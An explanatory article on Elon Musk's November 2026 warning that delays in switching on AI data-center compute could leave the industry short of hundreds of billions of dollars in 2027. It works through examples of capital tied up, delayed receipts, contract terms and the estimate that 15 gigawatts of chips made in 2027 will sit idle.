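# Why delays in switching on AI computing capacity raise the industry's need for cash: Elon Musk's November 2026 warning

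## What Musk said, and the terms needed to follow it

AI companies train and run their models in data centers, which are buildings full of specialised chips. Someone has to pay for the chips, buildings and power connections well before any customer pays to use them. The industry calls this computing capacity "compute" and usually measures it by the electric power it draws, in megawatts or gigawatts. (One gigawatt is a thousand megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) The payment-to-revenue lag is the number of months between paying for compute and receiving the first customer payment for its use. On 21 November 2026 Elon Musk, who heads Tesla, SpaceX and the AI developer xAI, warned on the social network X that a longer lag would leave the AI industry seeking hundreds of billions of extra dollars in 2027.

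### The exchange on X

Musk was replying to François Chollet, the AI researcher who created Keras, an open-source software library for deep learning. After a bad week for technology shares, Chollet said that either the AI build-out was over and demand for compute had peaked, or this was a rare chance to buy. 东方财富网's *马斯克最新警告：AI行业明年或面临数千亿美元的资金短缺* (2026), a report by the Shanghai news outlet The Paper, lists his reasons for buying, most of which concern scarcity. He said the price of renting graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work) at short notice was still rising, and makers of the two main kinds of memory chip used with them had in effect sold their output through 2029. He added that the compute used to train the most advanced models doubles about every five months, and that inference (running a finished model to answer users) earns margins of 70 to 85%.

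Sources disagree about who gave that last figure. *Elon Musk Warns the AI Industry Faces a Massive Cash Crunch* (Faisal, 2026) attributes it to Musk, while The Paper and an early China News Jingwei report, *马斯克最新警告：人工智能行业明年可能面临严重的资金短缺* (中新经纬, 2026), place it in Chollet's post. The difference matters a little because this is the only number in the exchange about whether AI makes money, and Musk did not vouch for it.

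Musk's reply, in the English text that Faisal reproduces, opened with the engineering: switching on so much compute, cooling it and keeping it running dependably is "incredibly hard". Musk went on to predict that the cash shortage in 2027 would be "nuts" too. If "cumulative industry delays" held up the first revenue from paid-for compute by even a few months, companies would need "hundreds of billions of incremental dollars just for working capital". The post ended with a question: "Where will that come from?" (Chinese outlets date it 22 November, almost certainly because it was already Sunday in Beijing.)

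Chollet was looking at the companies that sell chips, while Musk was writing about the companies that buy the equipment and then have to get it running. According to *马斯克再发警告：AI公司明年将面临“疯狂现金短缺”* (2026), a report by the Chinese service Zhitong Finance (智通财经), the post Musk answered showed chip makers' shares as cheap relative to their expected profits.

### Three claims of different kinds

The engineering claim, that very large groups of chips are hard to power, cool and run reliably, is the easiest to accept. Faisal cites S&P Global Market Intelligence on grid delays, power shortages and local opposition as obstacles to new data centers in the United States and Canada. In August, Musk had already estimated that about 15 gigawatts of compute produced in 2027 could not start up that year. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk warns 15GW of 2027 AI compute will sit idle* (2026) reproduces his post.

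Musk claimed that a delay of a few months across the industry requires hundreds of billions of dollars, but he showed no calculation. To check the figure, a reader would need to know how much compute the industry will have paid for, how much a gigawatt of it costs, and how long the delay lasts. Musk gave only the length of the delay, as "a few" months.

Two of Musk's words are also ambiguous. "Cumulative" probably refers to delays at successive steps, such as the grid connection, cooling and testing, which add up to a few months for a typical project. It could also mean the total delay over every project in the industry, but then a single late building could account for all of those months, and the sum of money would make no sense. "Incremental" means on top of some plan, so a company that budgeted for a six-month wait and then waits six months needs no extra cash. Musk did not say how much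 waiting the plan already includes.

Musk asked where the money will come from but did not answer, which is weaker than saying that nobody will provide it. The question is reasonable given the size of the market for AI debt. 东方财富网 cites a Federal Reserve report of 13 November that put debt issued for advanced computing infrastructure at more than $680 billion by October 2026, about five times the $130 billion for all of 2023. (Faisal gives a Goldman Sachs count of nearly $600 billion for AI-related debt worldwide, so the total depends on who is counting and what they include.) Another $200 billion, the least that "hundreds of billions" can mean, would add more than a quarter to the Federal Reserve's figure. Some lenders were already getting nervous. *Elon Musk warns more than 200 AI cloud companies face 'guppy-level death'* (Osmonbekov, 2026), published in Fortune, reports that in October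 Musk predicted "guppy-level death" for more than 200 small AI cloud companies as credit tightened.

Musk is an interested party. By Faisal's account, SpaceX closed roughly $40 billion of debt financing in October, mostly for graphics processors that it will deploy in early 2027. Musk therefore presumably knows what lenders are asking for, but he is also competing with the rest of the industry for their money. His post deserves some weight as testimony and not much as a forecast.

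### Who pays whom

The money moves between five kinds of company, and they get paid at quite different times.

A chip maker, most often Nvidia, sells the GPUs and is usually paid around delivery. A builder or landlord supplies the data center, which is called a powered shell if it has its electricity and cooling connected and is ready for servers. A cloud company typically buys the chips, installs them and rents out their use. Some cloud companies are hyperscalers, very large firms such as Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon that have big incomes from other businesses. Others are neoclouds, whose main business is buying AI chips, usually with borrowed money, and renting them out. The final customer is an AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which gets its money from subscribers, business users and investors. It normally pays as it uses the compute, but sometimes pays part of the price in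 advance (a customer prepayment).

The lender advances cash to the cloud company near the start so that the cloud company can pay the chip maker. It expects interest and repayments later, out of what the AI developer pays the cloud company. If the servers start late, the chip maker already has its money, but the loan's due dates stay the same unless somebody renegotiates them. The cloud company may then owe the lender before the AI developer starts paying.

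*算力疯狂扩产埋隐患？* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial wire Cailian Press (财联社), describes how a company must spend heavily on chips, servers, buildings, cooling and power before it can serve customers reliably, and must keep funding the project without the income it expected if construction, installation or testing overruns. This can happen even when demand is strong, because the company cannot reliably serve waiting customers if, for example, the cooling is not working.

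These roles overlap. SpaceX develops AI models and also buys its own chips. Nvidia sells chips and also helps its customers borrow. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter drawing on reporting by The Information, counts up to $164.5 billion of Nvidia guarantees and other commitments supporting new data centers, including agreements to pay landlords if tenants default and promises to buy capacity. Nvidia has also invested, or agreed to invest, more than $7 billion directly in AI cloud providers, which helps cover the part of a GPU purchase that lenders typically will not finance. A chip maker may therefore lose money if a cloud company fails, even long after it has been paid for its chips. Oracle, a cloud company building data centers for OpenAI, was defending its own funding when Musk posted, and IBTimes UK's *'Cash Shortage Is Also Going to Be Nuts'* (2026) put the two stories under one headline.

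### Four accounting terms and a small example

Suppose a small cloud company has raised $128 million from its owners and a lender (all figures are invented). At the start of January it pays $120 million for servers. From then on it spends $2 million a month on rent, staff and interest, whether or not the servers are running. A customer has agreed to pay $6 million a month for four years, starting when the servers work, which should be 1 April. The company's first loan repayment, of $10 million, is due on 30 June.

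The $120 million is **capital expenditure**, spending on long-lived assets such as chips, servers and buildings. Companies differ on when they count it, so their published totals are hard to compare. Until the servers are in use, the company records their cost on its balance sheet as **construction in progress**, the line for assets that it has bought or is building but is not yet using. When that figure rises, the company may be growing fast or struggling to put its assets into use, and an outsider often cannot tell which.

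**Working capital** is short-term assets minus short-term liabilities. Before buying the servers, the company has $128 million in cash and a $10 million repayment due within the year, so its working capital is $118 million. Afterwards it has $8 million in cash and the same repayment due, so its working capital is minus $2 million. The servers do not count as short-term assets because they are long-lived. Strictly speaking, then, money spent on chips is not working capital. Musk was using the phrase loosely, as people often do, to mean whatever cash a company needs to get through the payment-to-revenue lag. The hundreds of billions he described would not appear as working capital in company accounts.

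**Free cash flow** is the cash that comes in from operations minus the cash spent on long-lived assets. If everything goes to plan, the company collects nine monthly payments totaling $54 million in its first year and spends $24 million on running costs and $120 million on servers, so its free cash flow is minus $90 million.

Here is the same company with the servers on time and with the servers three months late:

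| | Servers start 1 April | Servers start 1 July |
|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure in January | $120 million | $120 million |
| Construction in progress on 30 June | none | $120 million |
| Customer payments received by 30 June | $18 million | none |
| Cash on 30 June, before the loan repayment | $14 million | $4 million short |
| Cash on 30 June, after the loan repayment | $4 million | $14 million short |
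| Free cash flow for the first year | −$90 million | −$108 million |
| Surplus over the whole four-year contract | $66 million | $60 million |

In the late case, the company runs out of cash at the end of April and is $14 million short by the end of June. It has spent no more on servers than it planned and has kept its customer. Over the life of the contract, it is only $6 million worse off, before interest on the extra borrowing. Free cash flow is deeply negative in both columns, so a negative figure in a year of heavy building is only a weak warning sign by itself.

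### A shortage of cash and a business that never pays

A second company buys the same servers and has the same running costs as the first, but its customer pays only $4 million a month. Its servers start on time, and its owners have put in far more money than it needs, so it never misses a payment. After four years it has still recovered $30 million less than it spent, and a bridging loan would not have changed that.

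The late company needs $14 million for a few months, while the punctual one needs a better price, cheaper servers or a different business. The two problems can overlap. If the late company's contract ends on a fixed date, it cannot make up the three lost months, and its surplus falls from $66 million to $48 million. Chips also lose value as newer ones arrive. If nobody will lend the $14 million, even a sound business can fail. Lenders often refuse because they doubt that the business will be profitable in the long run, so a cash shortage can be the first sign of doubts about profit.

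Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, took Musk's post to mean that the industry cannot continue without outside money. He is right in the sense that neoclouds and AI developers depend on lenders and investors at the present pace of building. The Federal Reserve report found that even the hyperscalers, which had needed little debt because of their strong cash flow, are starting to rely on it more. But the debt figures are much better evidence of this than Musk's post. The company in the example relied entirely on outside money for its first three months even when everything went to plan, as most railways and power stations have during construction. This early dependence does not show that the industry cannot support itself. Showing that would take evidence about prices, costs and how long the chips stay useful, which Musk did not offer.

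The post also doesn't support the optimistic reading. Faisal writes that Musk agreed that demand is strong, but Musk doesn't mention demand in the quoted text. Chollet's figure of 70 to 85% is relevant to profit, but only profit from inference, and developers also have to pay for training. A reader could accept every sentence Musk wrote and still think either that AI will be hugely profitable or that it is a bubble.

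According to *罕见！马斯克，突发警告* (2026), a report by the Chinese outlet 券商中国 (Brokers China), Chollet countered Musk by suggesting that, in the long run, friction in deployment might be the best thing that could happen to AI infrastructure. In his view, friction spreads the build-out over more years, lets suppliers keep their pricing power, and prevents a sudden glut by giving companies that sell AI applications time to prove themselves and catch up with spending on data centers. Chollet may well be right about the glut, but the benefit depends on whether the delay comes before or after a company pays for its chips. A cloud company that puts off ordering chips for six months keeps its cash during that time. If it has already paid and the chips sit in a warehouse for those six months, it still has to pay rent, wages and interest.

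## How a delay becomes a need for cash

A company pays for a data center in stages over a year or more, and the largest payment usually comes late, when the chips arrive.

### One project, from deposit to first receipt

Suppose a cloud company spends $1 billion on a site, with 35% going to the building, power and cooling and 65% to servers and networking. The total and the dates in this example are invented. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of the largest tech companies' spending, gives the same split for Google's technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

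| Step | Month | Cash paid | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits to suppliers of chips and electrical equipment | 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| Construction payments of $25 million a month | 1 to 12 | $300 million | $400 million |
| Chips arrive with an invoice, which the company pays a month later | 12 to 13 | $600 million | $1 billion |
| Installation and testing | 12 to 14 | running costs only | $1 billion |
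| Customer accepts the capacity | 14 | running costs only | $1 billion |
| First monthly bill | 15 | running costs only | $1 billion |
| First receipt | 16 | running costs only | $1 billion |

Makers of transformers and generators have long waiting lists, so they ask for a deposit to hold a place. The builder then bills each month for the work it has done. A large site usually takes more than twelve months to build. Meta won't start leasing two projects, in Texas and Louisiana, until 2028 and 2029, but Fitzgerald notes that Meta has already committed to provide 20% of their expected $41 billion cost.

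The chip maker normally sends its invoice on delivery, whether or not the building has power. Installation means putting the racks in place, connecting them to power, cooling and each other, and running all the chips together long enough to find the faulty ones. CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, said in 2026 that it has costs but no revenue during one to two months of installation. The customer then runs its own tests, and the rental period starts when it accepts the capacity. Cloud companies commonly bill at the end of each month and give customers 30 days to pay, so the first payment arrives two months after acceptance even if nothing goes wrong.

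The lag between payment and revenue varies by expense. In this project, the $600 million for chips is paid three months before revenue starts, the construction payments are made an average of nine and a half months before, and the deposits sixteen months before. The average lag, weighted by amount, is about six months.

If the cooling fails its tests in month 14 and takes three months to fix, every dollar is tied up three months longer, and the average lag rises to just over nine months. If instead the grid connection is three months late, and the company learns this early enough to postpone the chip delivery, only the $400 million it has already paid is tied up longer, and the average lag rises by little more than a month.

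### Capital tied up

Suppose the whole industry spends $1.2 trillion a year on compute, or $100 billion a month, and each dollar waits six months on average. At any moment the last six months of spending, $600 billion, is sitting in sites that do not yet earn anything. In general:

*capital tied up = monthly spending × payment-to-revenue lag*

If the lag grows from six months to nine, capital tied up grows from $600 billion to $900 billion. The lag the industry started with drops out of the difference:

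*extra capital tied up = monthly spending × months of delay = $100 billion × 3 = $300 billion*

Musk presumably had this kind of calculation in mind, since it easily reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. The $300 billion is a one-time increase in the cash tied up, not a new cost every year. It builds up over the three months when late sites should have been running, remains while the lag stays at nine months, and falls if companies catch up. The figure assumes an average delay of three months across all the spending. If half the sites are three months late and the rest are on time, the extra is $150 billion.

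When spending is growing, the formula overstates the effect of a delay, because companies spent the money tied up in late sites months earlier, when they were spending less. With a planned lag of six months and a delay of three, the extra capital tied up on any date is what the industry spent between nine and six months earlier. Suppose spending averages $100 billion a month in 2027 and grows at 54.5% a year. That growth rate comes from a scenario in *Could AI face a liquidity crisis in 2027?* (Feng, 2026), a note on whether big tech companies can pay for their own construction. Under these assumptions, the three-month delay ties up about $227 billion more in the middle of 2027 and about $282 billion more at the end of it.

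Growth also ties up capital without any delays. If every site in the same example is on time, the money in unfinished sites still rises from about $430 billion at the start of 2027 to about $665 billion at the end. Companies have presumably planned for that $235 billion increase, so it is not "incremental" in Musk's sense. But they have to raise it in the same year as any extra cash for delays, and from many of the same lenders.

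### Delayed receipts

A delay does not make the chips cost more. The companies would have paid the same $300 billion if the sites had opened on time, and what they are missing is the income from them. Suppose working capacity brings in 30% of its cost each year:

*receipts lost per month = extra capital tied up × yearly revenue as a share of cost ÷ 12 = $300 billion × 0.30 ÷ 12 = $7.5 billion*

That comes to $90 billion over a full year, but about $79 billion in the first year of the delay, because the backlog of late sites takes three months to build up.

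A company with idle servers also saves some running costs, mainly electricity, and the saving comes off the $90 billion. Tunguz (2026), a venture capitalist, estimates in *Who Captures the Most Margin in AI?* that power costs 75 to 80 cents a year for each watt of capacity, while CoreWeave's revenue is $9.15 a watt. Electricity is 8 or 9% of revenue on these figures, so the company saves at most about $8 billion of the $90 billion. The real saving is smaller because servers under test also draw power. Rent is a bigger cost, at nearly $2 a watt, but it is often still owed while servers are idle. CoreWeave's leases with the landlord Core Scientific are "take-or-pay", so CoreWeave owes rent whether or not it uses the space.

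The only interest to add to the missing receipts is interest on new borrowing. Companies already owed interest on the loans that paid for the chips and planned to pay it out of those receipts, so adding it would count the same dollars twice. If companies borrow the missing $90 billion evenly over a year at 8%, they pay about $3.6 billion in extra interest.

### When each sum is the real cash need

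Take two companies that each spend $1 billion a month on compute and expect a six-month lag.

One of them pays with short-term loans. When a site starts running, the company takes out a longer loan against the site and its customer contract, and uses it to repay the short-term lenders. It plans to owe those lenders $6 billion at any time. If the lag grows to nine months, it owes them $9 billion, because the long-term lenders will not pay out until the sites run. It then has to find another $3 billion or stop buying. Capital tied up is the right measure for this company because, even if its short-term lenders agree to wait, they cannot lend the same $3 billion to the next project.

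The other company raised ten-year funding before it started, or pays out of the profits of another business, so a delay doesn't force it to repay the $3 billion. It lacks only the income it expected, which at 30% of that sum a year is $75 million a month, or $900 million over a year. Delayed receipts are the right measure of this company's cash need, which is less than a third of the first company's.

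Adding both sums for the same company would mostly be double counting. The company with short-term loans loses its receipts, but it would have spent much of that money repaying a long-term loan it has not yet taken out.

The industry contains both kinds of company. If a share *q* of all spending rests on short-term loans of this sort, a three-month delay creates a need over the year of roughly:

*q × $300 billion + (1 − q) × $90 billion*

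This reaches $200 billion only if *q* is above about 52%. The true share is probably well below half, because hyperscalers do most of the spending, and they have other income and can sell long-dated bonds. On these inputs, a three-month delay more likely requires between $100 billion and $200 billion, which is less than "hundreds of billions".

### Spending in 2026 and forecasts for 2027

The inputs so far were round numbers. Fitzgerald totals the 2026 capital expenditure forecasts that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have given investors at $720 to $740 billion, as does EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026). In July, the data company FactSet estimated close to $800 billion. According to EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026), that figure included customer prepayments and finance leases,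 which are long leases that accountants treat much like purchases. A company has not yet paid most of the cash for a new finance lease, so totals that include these leases overstate the cash paid so far.

Estimates of spending across the whole industry differ even more. Faisal cites Goldman Sachs data that put AI capital expenditure near $1 trillion in 2026. Cailian Press reports that the research firm IDC forecasts only $521 billion of AI infrastructure spending for the year. IDC must be counting fewer kinds of spending, because its worldwide figure is well below the combined budgets of four companies.

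The companies have so far given investors no figures for their 2027 spending. Google expects its spending to "increase significantly", and Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more". Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely for the four together. Feng's scenario puts spending at $1.19 trillion for five companies (the same four and Oracle), and the bank Morgan Stanley expected $1.2 trillion of cloud capital expenditure worldwide, according to a September headline from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The near match between the last two figures is weak confirmation, because Feng extended the steep growth of 2026 for another year and says that the result is not a forecast.

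| Spending total | Per month | Extra capital tied up by a three-month delay | Receipts lost over a full year, at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, IDC: $521 billion | $43 billion | $130 billion | $39 billion |
| 2026, four companies' guidance: $720–740 billion | $60–62 billion | $180–185 billion | $54–56 billion |
| 2026, FactSet: about $800 billion | $67 billion | $200 billion | $60 billion |
| 2026, Goldman Sachs: about $1 trillion | $83 billion | $250 billion | $75 billion |
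| 2027, Fitzgerald, four companies: about $1 trillion | $83 billion | $250 billion | $75 billion |
| 2027, Feng, five companies: $1.19 trillion | $99 billion | $298 billion | $89 billion |
| 2027, Morgan Stanley, worldwide: $1.2 trillion | $100 billion | $300 billion | $90 billion |

The column on capital tied up can be checked without a forecast for 2027. If the planned lag is six months, a three-month delay in the middle of 2027 ties up what companies spent in the last quarter of 2026. The four companies had spent just over $515 billion by the end of September, so their guidance implies roughly $205 to $225 billion for the last quarter. Not all of it is for compute. Amazon, for example, also buys warehouses and vans, and its cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion of its $78.7 billion in spending in the third quarter. Excluding Amazon's spending outside the cloud business cuts the four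 companies' third-quarter total from $210 billion to about $183 billion. But these totals omit SpaceX and nearly all the neoclouds. A three-month delay to everything would therefore tie up something like $200 billion by mid-2027, even if spending stopped growing.

The 30% is harder to estimate. CoreWeave's revenue of $9.15 a watt is $9.15 billion a year for each gigawatt. If a gigawatt costs about $50 billion to build and equip, that is 18% of its cost. But CoreWeave's chief executive, quoted by Tunguz, put new four- and five-year contracts at $20 to $25 million per megawatt, which is 40 to 50% of cost. Companies that open sites in 2027 will presumably earn closer to the new prices, so 30% may be too low. At 40 to 50%, a three-month delay at $100 billion a month reduces receipts by $120 to $150 billion over a full year.

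The industry's shortfall from a delay should include only the lost payments from final customers. Tunguz models a company that rents compute from a cloud company for $9 a watt and sells the output of AI models for $15 a watt. When the servers are late, the cloud company loses $9 and the model company loses $15, but the model company also saves $9 in rent, so together they are $15 short rather than $24.

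With 2027 spending at $100 billion a month, a two-month delay ties up $200 billion. Delayed receipts would reach $200 billion in a year only if the delay lasted nearly seven months, assuming yearly receipts equal 30% of spending, or four to five months at the new prices. Musk's "few months" is therefore long enough to raise the need for cash by $200 billion if lenders expect their money back when sites open, but probably too short if they don't.

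Feng's note compares the five companies' capital expenditure over 2026 and 2027 with 95% of the cash their operations are likely to produce, and finds a gap of $558 billion that they would have to fill from savings, borrowing or elsewhere. Losing another $90 billion of receipts to a three-month delay would widen that gap by about a sixth. If the five instead held their 2027 spending at the 2026 level, the gap would shrink by $420 billion to $138 billion, so how much they decide to build affects their need for cash several times more than a three-month delay does.

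### The claim of 70 to 85% margins

Each month of delay costs more when a working chip earns more, so the margins of 70 to 85% from the exchange on X would raise the estimate of delayed receipts. A dollar spent on serving users brings in $3.33 at a 70% margin and $6.67 at an 85% margin.

The company in Tunguz's model pays $9 a watt and bills $15, which gives it a margin of 40%. To reach 70% at the same cost, it would have to bill $30 a watt, twice as much. The model depends on many assumptions about how busy the chips are and which AI model they run, and Tunguz warns of "meaningful error".

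The margin depends on which costs are counted. CoreWeave rents out chips and does not sell the output of models, but its accounts for the third quarter of 2026 show how much. Before interest, tax and depreciation (the yearly charge for equipment wearing out or going out of date), its adjusted margin was 62%. Its ordinary operating margin, which counts $1.89 billion of depreciation as a cost, was 6%. After $846 million of net interest, it lost $709 million. Someone who leaves out the cost of the chips can honestly report a very high margin on running models, but the lender who financed the chips still has to be repaid.

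The companies' own remarks are also discouraging. *Grok Bot is growing fast* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that SpaceX's AI bot has 800,000 paid weekly users and that Musk called its costs "unsustainably high" compared with its revenue. Meta told investors that its Muse model takes a lot of compute to run, and that it expects to make the model more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year so that it can become profitable. Some developers may well earn 70 to 85% on some models, but that is very unlikely to be the industry average.

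If it were the average, Musk's warning would be easier to believe. At $9 a watt for compute, those margins imply annual sales of $30 to $60 a watt, or 60 to 120% of the cost of the capacity at $50 billion a gigawatt. A three-month delay would reduce receipts by $180 to $360 billion over a full year. That estimate doesn't allow for the large share of compute that developers use for training, which brings in nothing directly.

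### The objection that chips are not working capital

Musk's loose use of the term does not by itself make his figure wrong, because a company that cannot pay a bill is in the same trouble whatever the bill is for. A stronger version of the objection is that companies usually try to pay for long-lived assets with long-term financing. Google's servers, for example, generally have useful lives of six years, and its data centers seven to 40. If companies financed these assets that way, they had the $300 billion in place before the delay began and do not have to raise it again, so they are missing only the delayed receipts.

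The objection therefore applies to the larger of the two sums when the funding is long-term, but not when a company has used short-term loans to build a site. It does not apply to the delayed receipts.

Equipment also loses value while it waits to be switched on. Three months is about 4% of a server's six-year life. If 65% of $1.2 trillion goes on servers and networking, a three-month wait uses up about $33 billion worth of that equipment's life each year. Microsoft is more exposed to this than Google, because about three-quarters of its capital expenditure goes on short-lived assets, mainly processors, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026). The loss will add to the companies' need for cash years later, when they replace the servers sooner than they would have liked, rather than in 2027.

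### The objection that late sites also postpone payments

If a site is late, some of the bills for it may be late too, as happened to Microsoft in the autumn of 2026. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*, reports that the company spent $45.2 billion in the September quarter, when it had forecast more than $50 billion. Microsoft then cut its forecast for 2026 from $175 billion to $170 billion because outside suppliers had not delivered computing capacity on time. Some contracts for GPU capacity had slipped into the first half of 2027, according to 金融界's *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on Business Insider.

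IREN, a neocloud that supplies Microsoft, had planned to reach $4 billion of yearly revenue by the end of 2026. It pushed that back to January or possibly the end of February 2027, and blamed a customer's design revision and its own suppliers' schedules. IREN did not name the customer, but EconoTimes cites a CNBC report that Microsoft had asked for a networking upgrade at IREN's sites. IREN's AI cloud revenue in the September quarter was $200 million, or $800 million a year, so up to $3.2 billion of yearly revenue was still to come. Each month of delay could cost it as much as $270 million in revenue. If the CNBC report is right, Microsoft's request let it hold its cash for longer while IREN waited to be paid.

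When one AI company delays paying another, the need for cash moves from the buyer to the seller, and the industry as a whole is no better off. It may be worse off, because a seller such as a neocloud has more trouble borrowing than a buyer such as Microsoft. The industry's need for cash falls only if companies delay payments to outsiders, above all chip makers.

In the $1 billion project, a company that postpones its chip delivery by three months keeps $600 million three months longer and loses $75 million of receipts. Across an industry that spends $100 billion a month, with 60% due when chips arrive, companies would hold on to $180 billion and lose less than $90 billion of receipts in the first year. Where this objection applies, companies would therefore have more cash in 2027 than they had planned, the opposite of Musk's conclusion.

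Whether it applies depends on the contracts:

| Contract | A delay needs less cash if | A delay needs more cash if |
|---|---|---|
| Chip purchase | the buyer can move the delivery date, or pays after the chips pass tests | the full price is due on delivery and the deposit is not refundable |
| Building lease | rent starts when the landlord hands over a working site | rent starts on a fixed date, or the tenant's own servers are what is late |
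| Construction | the builder bills for finished stages and owes damages for lateness | the builder bills monthly for labor and materials |
| Loan | repayments start when the site does | repayments have calendar dates |
| Customer contract | the customer has prepaid, or owes a minimum from a fixed date | the customer pays only after acceptance and can cancel if the site is late |

Public figures give only limited evidence of which terms are common. 金融界's *美股科技巨头加码“烧钱”！AI支出承诺超3万亿美元* (2026) puts the future spending commitments of Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle at more than $3 trillion. Meta accounts for over $800 billion of that, and slightly less than half of its share is for leases that have not yet begun, which it will pay over as long as 30 years. If a landlord finishes one of those buildings late, Meta's rent probably starts late as well. For Google, by contrast, Fitzgerald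 lists $924 billion of future purchases and only $152 billion of leases that have not begun and other obligations. If payment for chips is due on delivery, a late building does not postpone it.

Customers often pay for capacity only once it is available. *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026), citing The New York Times, reports that Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything Anthropic ordered.

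Microsoft's cut was $5 billion out of $175 billion, or less than 3%. It shows that late sites can postpone payments, but the amount is small next to a quarter's spending. The cut also came from capacity that suppliers failed to deliver, whereas Musk was describing compute that companies have already paid for, which leaves no large payment to postpone. The objection is strongest against estimates that multiply all of the industry's spending by the length of the delay, because companies will not yet have been billed for the chips in many late projects.

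### What "cumulative" delays can mean

In the calculations so far, "cumulative" means that delays at successive steps of a project add up. Four steps that each run three weeks late make a project twelve weeks late, or almost three months, so a project can fall "a few months" behind without a major failure at any one step. Delays add up this way only when the steps follow one another. If the grid connection and the cooling system are both late over the same three weeks, the project loses only three weeks.

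A total delay of three months could also mean the sum of the delays at all the industry's projects. Suppose the $1.2 trillion pays for 100 projects of $12 billion each. If one project opened three months late and the other 99 opened on time, the total delay would be three months. That would tie up $12 billion and cost $900 million in receipts. To tie up $200 billion, 17 projects would have to be three months late at the same time, and their delays would add up to 51 months.

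## The estimate that 15 gigawatts of chips made in 2027 will have to wait

Musk estimated that about 15 gigawatts of the AI compute made in 2027 could not start up that year, in a post twelve weeks before his warning about cash. 24/7 Wall St. dates the post to 29 August 2026. He called the figure a "consensus estimate" and said starting up the compute was "harder than just finding power", because companies also have to build the transformers, wiring, liquid cooling, "(massive) chillers" and complex networking.

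### Where the number comes from

Musk did not say whose consensus it was. Wallstreetcn's *马斯克：2027年生产的AI算力，或许无法在2027年真正通电上线*, a short Chinese news item, gives the arithmetic behind the estimate but doesn't name a forecaster either. The forecast was that factories would make 45 to 50 gigawatts of AI chips in 2027, and that new data centers would have power and room for 28 to 40 gigawatts, most likely about 33. Subtracting 33 from 47.5, the midpoint of the chip forecast, leaves 14.5 gigawatts, a little under a third of the year's chips. Across the full ranges, the gap could be anywhere from 5 to 22 gigawatts.

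Nearly all of the gap is in North America, where the forecaster expected 33 to 35 gigawatts of chips but only 17 to 23 gigawatts of new capacity. Subtracting those figures from the world totals leaves about 13.5 gigawatts of chips and 13 gigawatts of capacity everywhere else, so the rest of the world has no room for North America's surplus chips.

Three days later, Musk repeated the number in an address to the G20. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Musk warns G20 of a 15 gigawatt AI power shortfall by 2027* (2026) reproduces a summary written by SpaceX's Grok Bot that Musk reposted as his own summary of the speech. It changes "about 15" gigawatts to "at least" 15 and describes the problem as a shortfall of power, whereas Musk had earlier described a problem harder than finding power. He gave no new evidence for either change.

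"Consensus" is also hard to defend, because forecasts differ widely. In October, *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) forecast that the world would add more than 50 gigawatts of data centers in 2027. All three work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on chips and data centers. The paper was partly a reply to the investor Brad Gerstner, who had said on a podcast that about 25 gigawatts would get built and called this a hunch. If 45 to 50 gigawatts of chips are on the way, Gerstner's guess leaves 20 to 25 gigawatts waiting, and the SemiAnalysis forecast leaves roughly none.

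### Why the chips are ready before the building

A chip factory runs all year and makes a standard product within months. Musk said in his G20 address that output of AI chips is growing by 40 to 50% a year. Each data center, however, is a separate construction project that needs its own land, permits and power line. It can take more than four years from buying the land to opening, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026).

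Buyers also have good reason to order chips before they are sure their data centers will be ready. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* describes hyperscalers that would spend more if they could get the chips. A company that waits to order until its site has power will probably find that others have bought the next year's supply.

Before connecting a data center to the grid, the local utility has to check that its lines can carry the load, and often has to build a substation or new lines. 李's *SemiAnalysis：美国电网容量2027年或转负，AI数据中心被迫走向"自备电源"时代* summarizes a SemiAnalysis study of the American grid, which found that some utilities had promised developers hundreds of megawatts for 2027 and later moved the date to 2029 or beyond, usually without owing anything for the delay. New gas-fired power plants take four to six years. Wallstreetcn blames late delivery of power and says that the United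 States generates enough electricity, but the SemiAnalysis study forecasts that the grid will run out of spare capacity for large new customers as early as 2027.

Transformers change voltage, and a large site needs several sizes between the transmission line and the servers. 李 says the usual wait for high-voltage transformers, circuit breakers and gas turbines is three to four years. Business Report's *The US data center boom isn’t dying* puts the average wait for generation step-up transformers, which connect power plants to the grid, at more than three years. At those lead times, a company that wants the equipment in early 2027 had to order it in 2023 or 2024, before most of the chips it will serve had gone on sale.

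Electrical cable is easier to buy than a transformer, but electricians have to install it on site and cannot finish until the heavier equipment is in place. In a May 2026 forecast, Goldman Sachs listed shortages of labor and supplies as the most common causes of delay.

The newest AI servers produce too much heat for fans alone to remove, so pipes carry liquid past the chips to absorb it. Chillers, which are large refrigeration machines usually placed on the roof or beside the building, then cool the liquid. Without them, the servers cannot run at full load even if everything else is ready.

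A site in New Jersey shows how such delays add up. In March 2025 the developer DataOne planned to have 25 megawatts ready for the neocloud Nebius by July, 50 by September and 100 by the end of the year. Late deliveries from a few suppliers stretched the first phase from four months to six. The shell then went up very fast, but the electrical and cooling work inside took far longer. Knuhtsen and colleagues tracked the work on satellite images, which showed in mid-December that some chillers for the second 25 megawatts were still missing. They estimate that the first 50 megawatts were complete in January or February 2026, ten or eleven months after the announcement. That is still quick by industry standards, as they point out, so the delay was at least partly due to an overambitious schedule.

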